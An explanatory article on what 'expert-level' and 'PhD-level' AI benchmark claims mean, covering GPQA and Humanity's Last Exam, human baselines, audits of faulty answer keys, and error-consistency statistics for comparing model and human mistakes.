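# Expert-Level AI Benchmark Claims and the Difference Between Model and Human Errors

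## What "expert-level" and "PhD-level" claims assert

To call an AI model "expert-level" is to claim that it performs as well as trained specialists. "PhD-level" is the most familiar version of this claim. The evidence is usually a score on a test that human specialists have also taken, and the score only counts right answers. Two test-takers with the same score can fail on different questions, give different wrong answers and do very different amounts of harm when they are wrong. Anyone deciding how to use a model that "matches experts" therefore also needs to know how its errors compare with those of specialists.

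A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, so that different systems can take the same test. Many are multiple-choice. In a physics question that Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) reproduces, two quantum states last 10^-9 and 10^-8 seconds, and the test-taker must pick which of four energy differences is large enough to tell them apart. (Short-lived states have uncertain energies. Here the uncertainty is a bit less than a millionth of an electronvolt, so only the largest option, 10^-4 electronvolts, is large enough.) The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a sentence, in a set format, that names a letter. A program checks that letter against the answer key, and accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Because the program scores only the letter, a lucky guess earns the same credit as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning, and sound reasoning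 earns no credit if the final letter is wrong.

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test, and the choice of group makes a large difference. On the benchmark behind most PhD comparisons, specialists in the relevant field scored 65% and skilled people from outside it scored 34%, so a model that scored 50% could be described as above or below human level, depending on which group its developer cited.

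### From a test score to "an expert in any topic"

That benchmark is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and seven colleagues released in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. According to AI-Radar's glossary entry *GPQA*, PhD-level specialists wrote the questions and others at the same level checked them. The non-experts who scored 34% held PhDs in neighbouring fields and could search the web for as long as they liked, yet they did not do much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between 34% and 65% made GPQA attractive because it suggests that the questions require training in the field and that looking things up is a poor substitute. Most published results now come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts missed. Because of this selection, its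 human baselines differ from those of the full set.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and claimed at the top that it exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. OpenAI had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and o1 scored 77.3%, higher than they did. Further down, OpenAI said this does not mean that o1 is more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it is better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

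By the following summer, company leaders had dropped the qualification, at least in public remarks. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes chief executive Sam Altman at a briefing before the launch. Altman said that talking to GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, while GPT-5 felt like talking to "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert". A month earlier, Elon Musk had gone further, calling the chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything". Unlike the 2024 claim, which concerned accuracy on one science test, these claims covered every subject, and no single test could have supported them.

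Users found counterexamples within a day. Keegan (2025), in *GPT-5*, compared the launch event's promises with screenshots users were posting. GPT-5 included Indiana, Illinois and Texas when asked for the US states with an R in their names. It also answered three when asked how many times the letter b occurs in "blueberry", as The Journal also reported. When the technology site The Register asked for a map of the United States with each state named, GPT-5 named only Montana and Kansas correctly, labelling Oregon "Onegon" and Oklahoma "Gelahbrin".

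These examples are screenshots that people shared because they were funny, so they don't show how often GPT-5 failed. A technical fault also contributed. GPT-5 was a collection of models with a router that sent each query to either a fast model or a slower "reasoning" one. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Altman's explanation that the router had broken for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". But a few genuine counterexamples are enough to refute a claim of expertise in every topic, and the users who received the wrong answers wouldn't have known which model had produced them.

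GPQA scores are now so high that the test barely separates the best models. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash next at 95.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 93.7% in its comparison table. The ten best models on the Vals AI leaderboard were within 2.3 points of each other, a difference of four to five questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models for that reason, and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its model-ranking index in September. On this one test, the best models clearly outperform OpenAI's PhDs, since they score far above the 77.3% with which o1 overtook them.

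### Three things the claim can mean

"PhD-level" can mean that a model scores as well as PhDs on a particular test, that it could do a PhD's job, or that its answers deserve as much trust as an expert's. Speakers switch between these meanings without saying so, often in a single announcement, but each meaning requires different evidence.

The claim about scores is the easiest to check. It depends on who the human test-takers were, whether they worked under comparable conditions, whether the answer key is right and whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Chance variation can be estimated with the standard error, which is how far a score would typically move on a fresh set of similar questions. For accuracy p on n questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For o1's 77.3% on 198 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points over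 a human group could easily be chance. Outside testers broadly reproduce developers' figures on this benchmark. Vals AI measured 93.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 93.7% in OpenAI's table, though Vals AI's 73.2% for o1 is about four points below OpenAI's own figure.

The published score may also belong to a different version of the product from the one a reader uses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported a GPQA score of 88.4% for GPT-5 pro, which only some paying subscribers could use. OpenAI ran its evaluations at high reasoning effort, which it described as "the upper bound of what a user might experience". Users who reached their usage limit dropped to a mini version, and Vals AI measured GPT-5 mini at 80.3%. Both scores would have passed o1's mark, but someone reading "PhD-level" in a headline could not tell which score applied to the answers they were getting.

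A claim that a model can replace experts needs evidence from tasks that practitioners actually do, with the usual messy inputs. Specialists must complete the same tasks, and other specialists must judge the results. OpenAI had some evidence of this kind in 2025. On its internal benchmark of tasks from over 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering, GPT-5's output was as good as or better than the experts' in roughly half the cases. The result is impressive but weaker than "an expert in any topic", since the experts did better in the other half. In the same announcement, OpenAI cautioned that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional", which amounts to withdrawing the claim for medicine.

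Higher GPQA scores have not closed the gap between test performance and performance at work. On GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, GPT-6 Astra leads with 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis. A task counts only if the answer meets every criterion that experts wrote for it. The benchmark result has no human baseline, so it is not evidence that human professionals would do better. It does suggest that a score of 96% on short science questions is a poor guide to the share of document tasks a model will complete without a fault.

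The meaning of "PhD-level" also depends on what a PhD's work is. *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, proposed a modest definition: the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many doctoral programmes test this in an oral exam, by questioning the candidate on a list of papers. The post describes a similar test of GPT-5, using two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. One paper proved the algorithm optimal and the other proved it not optimal. The post concluded that GPT-5 would probably have passed, but that it still could not replace doctoral students, because they do original research and language models for the most part had not.

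That last argument is now out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. The distinction behind the argument holds up better. Passing an exam about research, producing a research result and sustaining a project for several years are separate abilities, and evidence for one is only partial evidence for the next.

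Trust is the most demanding of the three meanings. People consult an expert so that they do not have to check the answer, and a doctorate helps them choose whom to consult because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can solve graduate physics problems can nearly always read a map and count the letters in a word, so nobody tests physicists on those skills. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post made a similar point, that oral exams work for humans because humans cannot remember a lot of material without understanding it. If these abilities do not occur together in a model, the same exam result supports fewer conclusions about it.

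Justifying trust therefore requires evidence about the errors themselves, including whether the model gives any warning before it makes one. OpenAI has published a little of this evidence. It removed the charts from a set of questions about charts and reports that its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. A human expert would presumably have asked where the chart was. GPQA accuracy would not have revealed this improvement, because every GPQA question is complete and has a correct option.

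### What a score leaves out

The table gives an invented test of ten questions on which two test-takers both score 80%.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-taker A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| Test-taker B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |

A human specialist who misses questions 3 and 8 on a test gets the same score as a model that misses questions 5 and 6, although they share no errors. Their scores would also be the same if both missed 3 and 8. An employer who looks only at the scores before replacing the specialist with the model will expect no change, but the model will fail on two kinds of question that the specialist got right.

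Ten questions are too few to show that A and B differ. If each missed two questions at random, they would share no errors 62% of the time (28 of the 45 possible pairs of errors for B include neither of A's). On a test of 198 questions, two test-takers scoring 80% would each make about 40 errors and would share about eight if the errors were independent. An overlap well above or below eight would suggest that they are not. The comparison gets hard again near a perfect score, where a model might make only seven errors.

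What can be called an error pattern has four parts, one of which is the question, subject or condition in which the errors occur. o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond overall, but OpenAI's figures by subject were 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. It got about one physics question in fourteen wrong and more than one chemistry question in three, so a physicist and a chemist had reason to draw different conclusions from the overall score.

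The content of an error is the wrong answer itself. On a multiple-choice test it is one of three wrong letters, but in ordinary use it can be anything, and the content affects whether anyone will notice the error. Hardly any reader would accept "Gelahbrin" as a state, but a list of states containing the letter R that includes Illinois looks fine until someone checks the spelling.

Severity is the harm or inconvenience that an error causes. Accuracy does not measure it, because every error counts equally. A user who gets a misspelt map has to ask again. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025), a linguistics blog post about those GPT-5 maps, quoted a news report of a man who came away from conversations with ChatGPT believing that sodium bromide could replace table salt. Three months later he was in an emergency room with bromide poisoning.

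The remaining part is repeatability, which is whether the same error comes back when the model tries again. The Language Log post describes asking GPT-5 for an illustrated timeline of US presidents and then letting it correct itself. Over eight attempts it kept producing incorrect or misspelt names, including a next-to-last president called Edward Wierdl who was gone by the second attempt. Running a model many times and taking the most common answer can sometimes remove errors that vary like this, but not errors that recur. When OpenAI did this with 64 attempts per question, o1's score on a mathematics competition rose from 74.4% to 83.3%, but its score on GPQA Diamond rose only from 77.3% to 78.0%. o1's most common answer was therefore wrong on about 22% of those science questions, and asking again would not have helped much.

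Jaggedness is the usual word for an error pattern in which a system does hard tasks well but fails on some that people find easy. This unevenness can occur within a single subject. The Language Log post also reports that GPT-5 wrote a perfect list of the states with their capitals and areas, so the model could supply the names and failed only when it had to draw them. The problem continued into 2026. In August, Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) discussed another badly labelled map that someone had made with OpenAI tools and put into a presentation.

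Some jagged errors may matter little in practice. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, notes that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one grade-school mathematics problem, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. Epoch AI compares these slips to human cognitive biases (people get that mathematics problem wrong too) and suspects that their practical relevance is limited, because a model will tend to catch its own mistakes in a longer piece of work. That may well be right for mistakes that surface later in the task, as the missing car would, but it is less reassuring when someone acts on the model's first answer.

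## Checking the human baseline and the answer key

A weak human baseline can make a model look more expert than it is, and a faulty answer key can mark its correct answers wrong. It makes sense to check both, along with how the test-makers chose the questions, before comparing model and human errors.

### Who took the test

Readers often have too little information to check a human baseline. When OpenAI announced that o1 had outscored experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, it did not say how many experts took the test, how much they were paid, how long they had or what tools they could use.

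*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, lists what a developer should publish about a human baseline. The list includes the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and what time, resources and incentives they had. It also includes any differences between the humans' test and the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with this standard. The developers gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

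The field matters most, because experts usually answer only questions in their own specialty while the model answers all of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes one such comparison, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens such as influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. According to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists, each of whom answered a subset matched to their field. The models answered the whole set and scored between 48.3% and 61%. An expert who had to answer everything would presumably have scored lower, so in that respect the comparison favours the humans. But the average can hide a weak subject, as o1's did with chemistry, so a laboratory could not use it to judge whether a model could replace its poxvirus specialist. A simple fix is to compare the model with each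 expert separately, on that expert's own questions.

Time limits and available tools can change human scores considerably. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and help from colleagues. Banning language models is necessary to measure human performance, but banning help from colleagues is more debatable, since specialists often ask for it at work.

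Pay can also lower a human baseline. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR paid contractors to do software tasks under a scheme designed to collect successful attempts. The scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR thinks this made its measure of human ability artificially low, which would make models look better by comparison.

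*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, used a more careful human baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant, and the best attempt became the baseline. If two experts each succeed half the time, independently, the better of their two attempts succeeds 75% of the time. A model that matches this baseline has therefore done better than a typical expert, whereas one that passes SecureBio's 31% has only beaten the median.

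A ranking against human competitors can make a model look better than it is for a similar reason. On *ALE-Bench* (2025), which uses problems from programming contests, OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a rating in the top 11.8% of humans. The rating system rewards high scores and does not penalise low ones, so a model can rate well with a few excellent results and many poor ones. *ALE-Bench* warns that the rating tends to overstate AI ability and recommends looking at average performance and its spread.

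### How the questions were chosen

People cite two human baselines for GPQA Diamond, about 70% and about 81%. The lower one comes from people OpenAI recruited, who scored just under 70% according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The higher one, which the benchmark directory LabIndex gives as 81.3%, is the accuracy of the expert validators who checked the questions when the benchmark was built. Their answers helped decide which questions went into the Diamond subset, so their score on it is partly a result of that selection.

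Selecting questions that a validator answered correctly inflates that validator's score. Suppose 100 questions are equally hard and any expert has a 65% chance of answering each one correctly. If the test-makers keep only the questions that one validator got right, that validator scores 100% on them, but a new expert would still average 65%. The real rule must have been looser, since the validators scored 81.3%. The test-makers probably kept some questions that a validator had answered wrongly before accepting the official answer. The GPQA team made a similar allowance on the full benchmark. Discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognised in hindsight raises their accuracy from 65% to 74%, but nobody makes this adjustment for models.

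OpenAI's panel had no part in choosing the questions, so its score is the better guide to how new experts would do, even though the panels may also have differed in time, pay and effort. In 2024, o1 scored 77.3%, which was above one panel's score and below the other's, so whether it had "surpassed PhDs" depended on which panel it was compared with. The best models now score higher than both panels.

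Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) instead selected its questions based on how AI models answered them. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, before submitting it. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, and at most one could get a multiple-choice question right. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions.

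GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The paper describes these results as a marked gap between models and the "expert human frontier", but its results table has no human score. The organisers acknowledge that the scores are low partly by design, because they had discarded the questions that models could answer. The discarded questions may have included many that models get right and specialists get wrong. Comparing human and model errors on the remaining questions will therefore overstate how often only the model is wrong.

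The filter also concentrates bad questions. A model will nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong, so nearly all such questions get through. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which produced questions the models failed. If each attempt were a separate question and, say, 5% had wrong answers, there would be 3,500 faulty questions. If all of them got through, they would make up 27% of the 13,000. If stronger models let only 7,000 questions through, half would be faulty. Human review is supposed to catch these questions afterwards, but the HLE reviewers, who had graduate degrees in their fields, were not expected to verify each solution in full.

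### What a wrong answer key does to a score

If 10 of the official answers on a 100-question, four-option multiple-choice test are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, and all ten of its recorded errors are errors in the answer key. A weaker model can gain a point by choosing the same wrong answer that appears in the key. If a model's true accuracy is *a* and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, its expected score is 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*)/3.

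| True accuracy | Expected score | Recorded errors per 100 questions | Recorded errors where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64.0% | 36.0 | 7.0 (19%) |
| 95% | 85.7% | 14.3 | 9.5 (66%) |
| 100% | 90.0% | 10.0 | 10.0 (100%) |

The same ten wrong answers in the answer key account for a fifth of the weaker model's recorded errors and two-thirds of the stronger model's. As models improve, faults in a fixed test make up a growing share of their recorded errors.

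These faults can look like errors peculiar to models. Specialists who share the question author's misconception will agree with the wrong key. If they do so on five of the ten faulty questions, experts will appear able to answer five questions that a perfect model gets wrong. Several strong models may also give the same true answer and all be marked wrong, which looks like a shared weakness. GPQA selected questions on which expert validators agreed with the key, but this doesn't remove wrong keys when the validators share the author's mistake. When good models agree with each other but not with the key, evaluators should recheck it, though the models may also share a misconception.

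GPQA Diamond may have reached this point. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the benchmark's questions, or roughly 16 of 198, may be invalid. The top score on Vals AI's archived leaderboard is 95.45%, which is nine errors. If the key had 16 wrong answers, someone who answered every question correctly would be marked wrong 16 times, more often than the top model. Perhaps the estimate is too high, or some of the invalid questions still have a guessable answer. Models may also have learned the official answers in training, in which case the last few points measure agreement with the key rather than knowledge of science.

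### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, became suspicious of HLE's questions after trying its agents on them, so it had experts and its own tools check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the official answer or the reasoning behind it for about 29% of them (plus or minus 3.7 points). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* reported this result and FutureHouse's release of a smaller, vetted set of questions.

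One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, but only five atoms of it have ever been made, it is predicted to be a solid, and geochemists do not count it as part of terrestrial matter. A model that named a naturally occurring gas would have lost the point, and its answer would have counted as a failure at expert-level chemistry.

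The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, ran their own checks and reported lower numbers. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers across the public set. The figure was about 18% on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, but rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the difference from FutureHouse's 29% therefore seems to come from the review procedure. The organisers also argue that some answers are based on laboratory experience that no published paper records, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. Both points are reasonable, and an outside reviewer could reject a good answer because it lacks a citation. But the rules for contributors required unambiguous answers that experts in the field would accept, and even on the organisers' figure, more than one question in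 seven doesn't meet that standard.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts from inside and outside Alibaba checked each question, its answer and its worked solution separately, and language models attempted the questions repeatedly as a cross-check. The experts passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the repaired questions had only a faulty worked solution, which does not affect scores, so the number of repairs overstates the number of wrong answers in the key.

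One repaired computer science question describes a setup in which a small model drafts text and a large model accepts or rejects each word. The task was to give the rate at which the large model would accept the drafts if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that computer chips introduce small numerical differences. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, so Zhai and colleagues corrected the answer key.

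The corrections raised scores by an average of 7 to 10 points on the full set and 30 to 40 points on questions where the statement or the answer had been faulty. GPT-5.2's score, for example, rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the faulty questions. Dividing its overall gain by its gain on the faulty questions gives 26%, and the result is similar for most of the other models. If scores on the untouched questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the questions had a fault that affected scoring.

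The corrections also showed that some of the models' apparent overconfidence was justified confidence in correct answers. The organisers of HLE had reported that models gave wrong answers with great confidence. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the faulty questions. However, Zhai and colleagues used models to help check the answers and then scored models against the result, which could bias the key towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which limits the problem but may not remove it.

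### Re-grading physics

Low scores on physics benchmarks had suggested that models were far behind physicists, but physicists who used the models reported that they were very capable. To find out which was right, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty and graduate researchers examine six benchmarks. For four of them, they collected the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong on and asked physics PhD students to decide whether the fault lay with the model, the benchmark (a wrong key or a defective question) or the grader (the program that compares the model's answer with the key).

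The reviewers attributed 143 of 250 rejected answers to problems with the benchmark, 95 to the grader, and only 12 to errors by the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. After the team repaired or removed faulty questions and replaced the graders, GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores rose on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
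|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Part of the rise on the first four benchmarks is mechanical, because the team looked for faults only among questions the model had failed and then deleted the faulty ones. In the run used for the HLE-Physics audit, graders accepted an answer to 104 of 202 questions, or 51%. Deleting 86 faulty questions turns this into 104 of 116, or 90%, without any answer changing. The deletions are legitimate if the 86 questions really were faulty, but that depends on the reviewers' judgment, and they did not always agree. When two people reviewed the same question, they chose different labels 29% of the time, and a third review settled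 the label. On HLE-Physics, 13 of these disagreements were over whether the error was in the benchmark or the model's answer. Restoring all 13 questions as model failures would still leave 104 of at most 129, or about 81%, so these disagreements could explain at most part of the increase.

CritPt is a better test, because specialists reviewed every question in a subset of 56, regardless of the model's answers. They found faults in 21 of them, although Epoch AI notes that CritPt challenges had already received an average of more than 40 hours of expert review each. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on this subset even before any repairs, so most of the rise seems to come from the grading. The weak point is that the official solutions are secret, so reviewers had to work out their own, with one reviewer per question and AI assistance allowed. Ansari and colleagues point out that Anthropic corrected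 CritPt separately and measured 88.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, which suggests that the result does not depend on one team's reviewers.

Mathematics has had the same problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. After human checks, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose but the order of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A faulty answer key can thus be good enough for ranking models, since they all lose points on the same questions, but it is much less useful for judging whether a model has reached a human level or for studying its errors.

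The physics audit also shows some of the real model errors that remain once the false ones are removed. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still answered correctly at most once in four attempts. In one, it found the three required numbers (48, 16 and 128) all four times but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it applied a valid centre-of-mass rule to a case where the rule does not hold, because the fragments could land at different times. In both cases, the model had the relevant physics right but misapplied it to the question.

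## Comparing which questions models and people get wrong

Once the faulty questions are removed, the remaining errors are the test-takers' own, and an evaluator can check whether a model and a person get the same questions wrong. This requires each test-taker's result on every question and a way to distinguish real overlap from the overlap two good test-takers would have by chance.

### Counting shared errors

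The standard measure is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced to compare image-recognition systems with people. It starts with the share of questions that two test-takers both get right or both get wrong. This share means little on its own, since two people who each get 95% right will match on about 90% of the questions even if their errors are unrelated, because both are nearly always right.

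The next step is to work out how much agreement chance would produce. If the two accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the errors are independent, both test-takers are right with probability *p*₁*p*₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Adding these gives the expected agreement:

expected = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that there could be. This is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree:

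kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means the two results match on every question, 0 means they match as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they match less often than that.

Suppose A and B each score 80% on a test of 200 questions, so each gets 40 wrong. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, regardless of which questions they get wrong. Kappa then depends only on how many questions they both get wrong.

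| Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 32 | 32 | 128 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 144 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two test-takers who never get the same question wrong still have a kappa of only −0.25, because so few errors limit how much they can disagree. Kappa can reach −1 only if both score 50%.

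Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a way to interpret the numbers in between. When two test-takers have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share of results one would have to copy from the other to produce the overlap. In the third row, B in effect copies A's results on half of the questions and is right or wrong independently on the rest. Copying gives B 20 of A's 40 errors. On the other 100 questions, A makes 20 errors and B shares a fifth of them, or four, for a total of 24 shared errors.

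This reading is unreliable when the accuracies differ. If A scores 80% and B scores 95%, B misses only ten questions, so kappa is at most 0.35 even if A misses all ten too. If B has a perfect score, kappa is 0 whichever questions A misses. A low value can therefore mean that the two miss different questions or that one is much more accurate.

This is a serious problem for the tests behind expert-level claims. GPT-6 Astra missed about seven of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond, and an expert scoring 70% would miss 59. Kappa for this pair must lie between −0.07, if they share no errors, and 0.16, if the expert also missed all seven. Chance alone would produce about two shared errors, and each additional shared error raises kappa by 0.03. Seven errors are too few to tell whether the model tends to miss the same questions as an expert, and some of them may be faults in the answer key.

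Even a test with more errors gives an imprecise estimate of kappa. Klein and colleagues measure the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a random set of questions from the original ones, allowing repeats, recalculate kappa each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the pair with 24 shared errors, this interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.65. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. With few questions and scores near 0% or 100%, the estimates also tend to be too low, because some of the random draws contain no errors by one of the test-takers and kappa drops to zero. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 questions per test-taker and an accuracy of around 75%, no higher than 90%.

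### Comparing the wrong answers themselves

Error consistency treats all shared errors alike. If two systems both misidentify a photograph of a bear, the score is the same whether they both call it a cat or one calls it a cat and the other a book. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures that account for which wrong answer each system gives.

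Misclassification agreement is another kappa, calculated only from the questions that both test-takers got wrong. Observed agreement is the share of these questions on which they gave the same wrong answer. Expected agreement is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each uses each answer. Suppose A and B chose the same wrong letter on 16 of their 24 shared errors, and each chose all four letters equally often. Observed agreement is 0.67, expected agreement is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, and misclassification agreement is (0.67 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.56.

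That figure is slightly too high for a four-option test. Each question has only three wrong answers, so two people who guess blindly and are both wrong will pick the same answer a third of the time. Using one-third as the chance level lowers the result to 0.5. The difference is negligible when there are many possible answers, as in most image tests. Uncertainty is a bigger problem, because with only 24 shared errors the margin of error is about 0.25 either way.

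The other measure is class-level error similarity, which does not require the two test-takers to have seen the same items. For each class (a correct answer such as "bear"), it compares how the two test-takers distribute their wrong answers. For example, one might mistake bears mostly for dogs and the other mostly for cats. The difference is measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The evaluator multiplies each class's divergence by the number of errors the two test-takers made on that class, sums the results to get a total distance D, and converts it into a similarity of 1/(1 + D). Because D grows with the number of errors, a longer test gives a lower similarity even when the proportions of errors are the same, which makes values from different tests hard to compare.

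These measures can give conflicting results. On heavily distorted images, Xu and colleagues found some pairs of systems that failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers. Other pairs shared relatively few failures but tended to give the same wrong answer when both failed. An evaluator who reports only one measure could describe the same two systems as alike or different, depending on which measure they chose.

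### How alike are two people?

A kappa between a model and a person means little without knowing how well two people agree. People don't agree perfectly, because they differ in what they know, where their attention lapses and how they guess. If two specialists have a kappa of 0.33 with each other and a model has a kappa of 0.30 with each of them, the model is about as similar to each specialist as they are to each other, even though 0.30 looks low on a scale that goes up to 1.

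The comparison with people also helps to interpret kappas above zero, because some agreement arises just from some questions being harder than others. Suppose A and B each have a 95% chance of answering correctly on half of the 200 questions and a 65% chance on the other half. They still average 80%, and their errors are independent within each half. They will share about 12.5 errors instead of eight, nearly all of them on the hard questions, which gives a kappa of 0.14. Two test-takers who work in different ways could get this result, so Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy.

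Two people may not agree at all if the test is too hard. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted 65 combinations of image distortion and severity by how far they reduced human accuracy. Under the most extreme distortions, people were guessing and had little error consistency with one another, so low agreement with a model would be uninformative. Under the more informative moderate distortions, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, meaning their wrong labels resembled human ones. But the models' error consistency with people remained below that between people, so models and people were still failing on different images.

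### The early results on images

Geirhos and colleagues provided the first clear evidence that AI systems can match people's accuracy without making the same errors. The systems they tested are now outdated, but the study's design is still a good template. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, and 16 image classifiers sorted the same images. Some of the images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

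On 1,280 of these mixed images, the average kappa between two people was 0.33. For ResNet-50, a standard classifier, the average kappa with people was 0.07. CORnet-S, a classifier designed to resemble the brain's visual system, had no higher kappa with people, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71. AlexNet, from 2012, had a slightly higher kappa with people (0.08) than either of them. More accurate classifiers made errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or the mixed images.

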